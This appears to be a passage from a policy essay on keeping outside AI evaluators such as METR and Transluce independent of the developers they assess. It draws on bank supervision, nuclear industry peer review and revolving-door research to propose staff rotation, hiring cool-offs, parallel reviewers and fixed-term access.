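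Who does the supervising also matters. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks with state charters, at intervals set by law. Both apply the same rules and the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Because the law determines whose turn it is, a bank can't arrange to see the more lenient supervisor in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) therefore uses the rotation to compare how each supervisor treated the same bank.

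Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks reported worse loans, held more capital and earned lower returns under federal supervisors. The state supervisors' leniency was harmful, because banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the state supervisors' leniency partly to their greater concern for the local economy and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that the supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. An honest overseer can therefore become lenient out of concern for the side effects of being strict. A METR researcher might similarly worry that a harsh report on Anthropic would help a less careful rival. But the study compares two institutions with different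 responsibilities, and it doesn't isolate the effect of working on the premises.

The best-known evidence about that effect comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report found that the supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. Supervisors also feared contradicting their own superiors, whose search for consensus weakened the findings. Moving the examiners out of the banks would not have solved that problem.

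Beim relied on interviews held after a disaster, when warnings tend to look clearer than they did at the time. But the New York Fed commissioned the review and had little reason to want such a harsh finding. Its supervisors also became deferential even though it had far more authority than any AI evaluator has.

Even examiners who work inside a bank and have legal powers can miss what it leaves out of its reports. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of complex bets run from London. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that the bank had omitted the portfolio's data from routine reports to its regulator, and that the regulator failed to pursue the missing reports despite having dozens of examiners on site.

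Bank examiners can demand a bank's records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a dangerous practice and remove its managers. METR has none of these powers. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

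Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic agreed to METR's publication rights. Those rights address part of the objection, because METR can now publish embarrassing findings without Anthropic's permission. They don't address the point about revocation, because nothing in the announced terms would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a report it disliked, although it would have to do so publicly.

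The comparison with bank examiners also fails on confidentiality. Examiners' ratings and reports are confidential, and the public accepts this because the examiner's agency can force the bank to change. METR has no agency behind it, so its influence comes mainly from publishing, and each redaction weakens it more than it would weaken an examiner. American law also lets a bank show privileged legal documents to its regulator without losing the privilege against anyone else. Anthropic has no such protection when it shares these documents with METR, so it has a good reason to withhold them, though a change in the law could remove that reason.

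### Why nuclear operators were candid with one another

The American nuclear industry also kept its reviews secret, and still got results without giving the reviewers legal powers. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which included experienced staff from other companies' plants, watched people work on site and interviewed them. Joseph Rees studied the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

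The institute gave its findings to the company and did not publish them. Rees argues that this encouraged candour, because plant staff could discuss their mistakes without newspapers reporting them. Reviewers who ran reactors themselves were also harder to mislead, and could suggest remedies that had worked elsewhere.

Companies had several reasons to act on the confidential reviews. The institute told the industry's chief executives, in front of their peers, how their plants compared. The industry's insurer required companies to belong to the institute, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut a plant down. The companies also knew that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, which is why Rees's book is titled *Hostages of Each Other*.

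At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute's private criticism had more effect after the regulator acted. The institute had warned the plant's owner about poor management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

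The chemical industry also set up its own safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care, after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In contrast to Rees's nuclear case, King and Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that companies in the programme improved more slowly than those outside it. In the period they studied, the programme had no outside checks and did not expel members for poor performance. Nuclear safety also improved for other reasons, including stricter regulation, so Rees's case can't show how much peer review achieved alone.

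AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' interest in one another's safety, because the Hugging Face attack brought scrutiny to the whole industry. But American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little when a neighbour adopted their safety practices. AI developers compete directly, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed. Anthropic would not welcome OpenAI engineers into its training team, so reviewers would have to come from organisations that don't build competing models.

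OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce shares one useful feature with the nuclear system. The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release. A confidential report can change a company's behaviour if it reaches people who have that power and use it. No regulator backs the committee, so the report's effect depends on how willing the members are to overrule the company's executives.

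### Keeping insiders independent

American bank regulators limit how long the same person can lead the supervision of a large bank, usually to about five years. An AI evaluator could rotate its staff gradually, so that the team keeps what it has learned. If METR replaced two of its six people at Anthropic each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience. But the replacements would still work for METR, so rotating staff would not help if the organisation itself had become too attached to its position. A different organisation should therefore take over from time to time.

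Evaluators may be lenient towards a company they hope will hire them, and limits on later employment are meant to reduce that incentive. Under American law, a senior bank examiner who worked on a bank for two or more of their last twelve months can't take pay from it for a year after leaving the regulator. Evidence about whether the prospect of such jobs corrupts judgement is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts inflated ratings only for companies that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was tougher, which suggests banks were paying for expertise in strict rules rather than rewarding favours.

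AI evaluators are closer to the credit analysts, because they work for private organisations and exercise a lot of discretion. A one-year ban on joining the developer seems reasonable, with a rule against discussing jobs while working there. The ban would make recruitment harder in a small field, so evaluation organisations might have to pay staff during the waiting period. OpenAI's protocols already include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. The rule should also cover takeovers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, but a ban on hiring individual evaluators would not have prevented the sale.

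A second reviewer can reveal leniency that the first doesn't notice. Agarwal and colleagues could measure it because they had a long record of examinations, but AI evaluators will have only a few. Suppose a strict evaluator reports a serious problem in 40% of its reviews and a lenient one in 20%. After five reviews each, there is a 36% chance that the lenient one has reported at least as many problems as the strict one. If the two alternated, it would take many years to learn which was stricter. Having both examine the same evidence at the same time would show much sooner where they disagree and why.

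Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has arranged for one assessor to check another's conclusions. OpenAI gave its four assessors different subjects, so none will routinely do this. At Anthropic, both METR and Faculty will assess whether models behave as intended, and the company could ask them the same question separately. But Faculty's owner, Accenture, expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years and may not want to offend its first major client. Someone with no continuing business at Anthropic would be a better choice. METR would also benefit from a critical reader within the organisation, but its six evaluators are currently isolated from their colleagues, who therefore cannot see the evidence.

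Finally, access should last for a fixed term that the developer can't cut short because of a finding. Transluce's six weeks of access will end around mid-January, and OpenAI has yet to settle the details of the longer assessment planned for early 2027. Transluce may therefore be writing about OpenAI while negotiating with it for better access. OpenAI could remove that pressure by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report. For a longer placement such as METR's, the contract could run for two years and let an outside arbitrator end it early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality. An evaluator who wrote an unwelcome report in the third month would then still have 21 months of access to see how the company responded.
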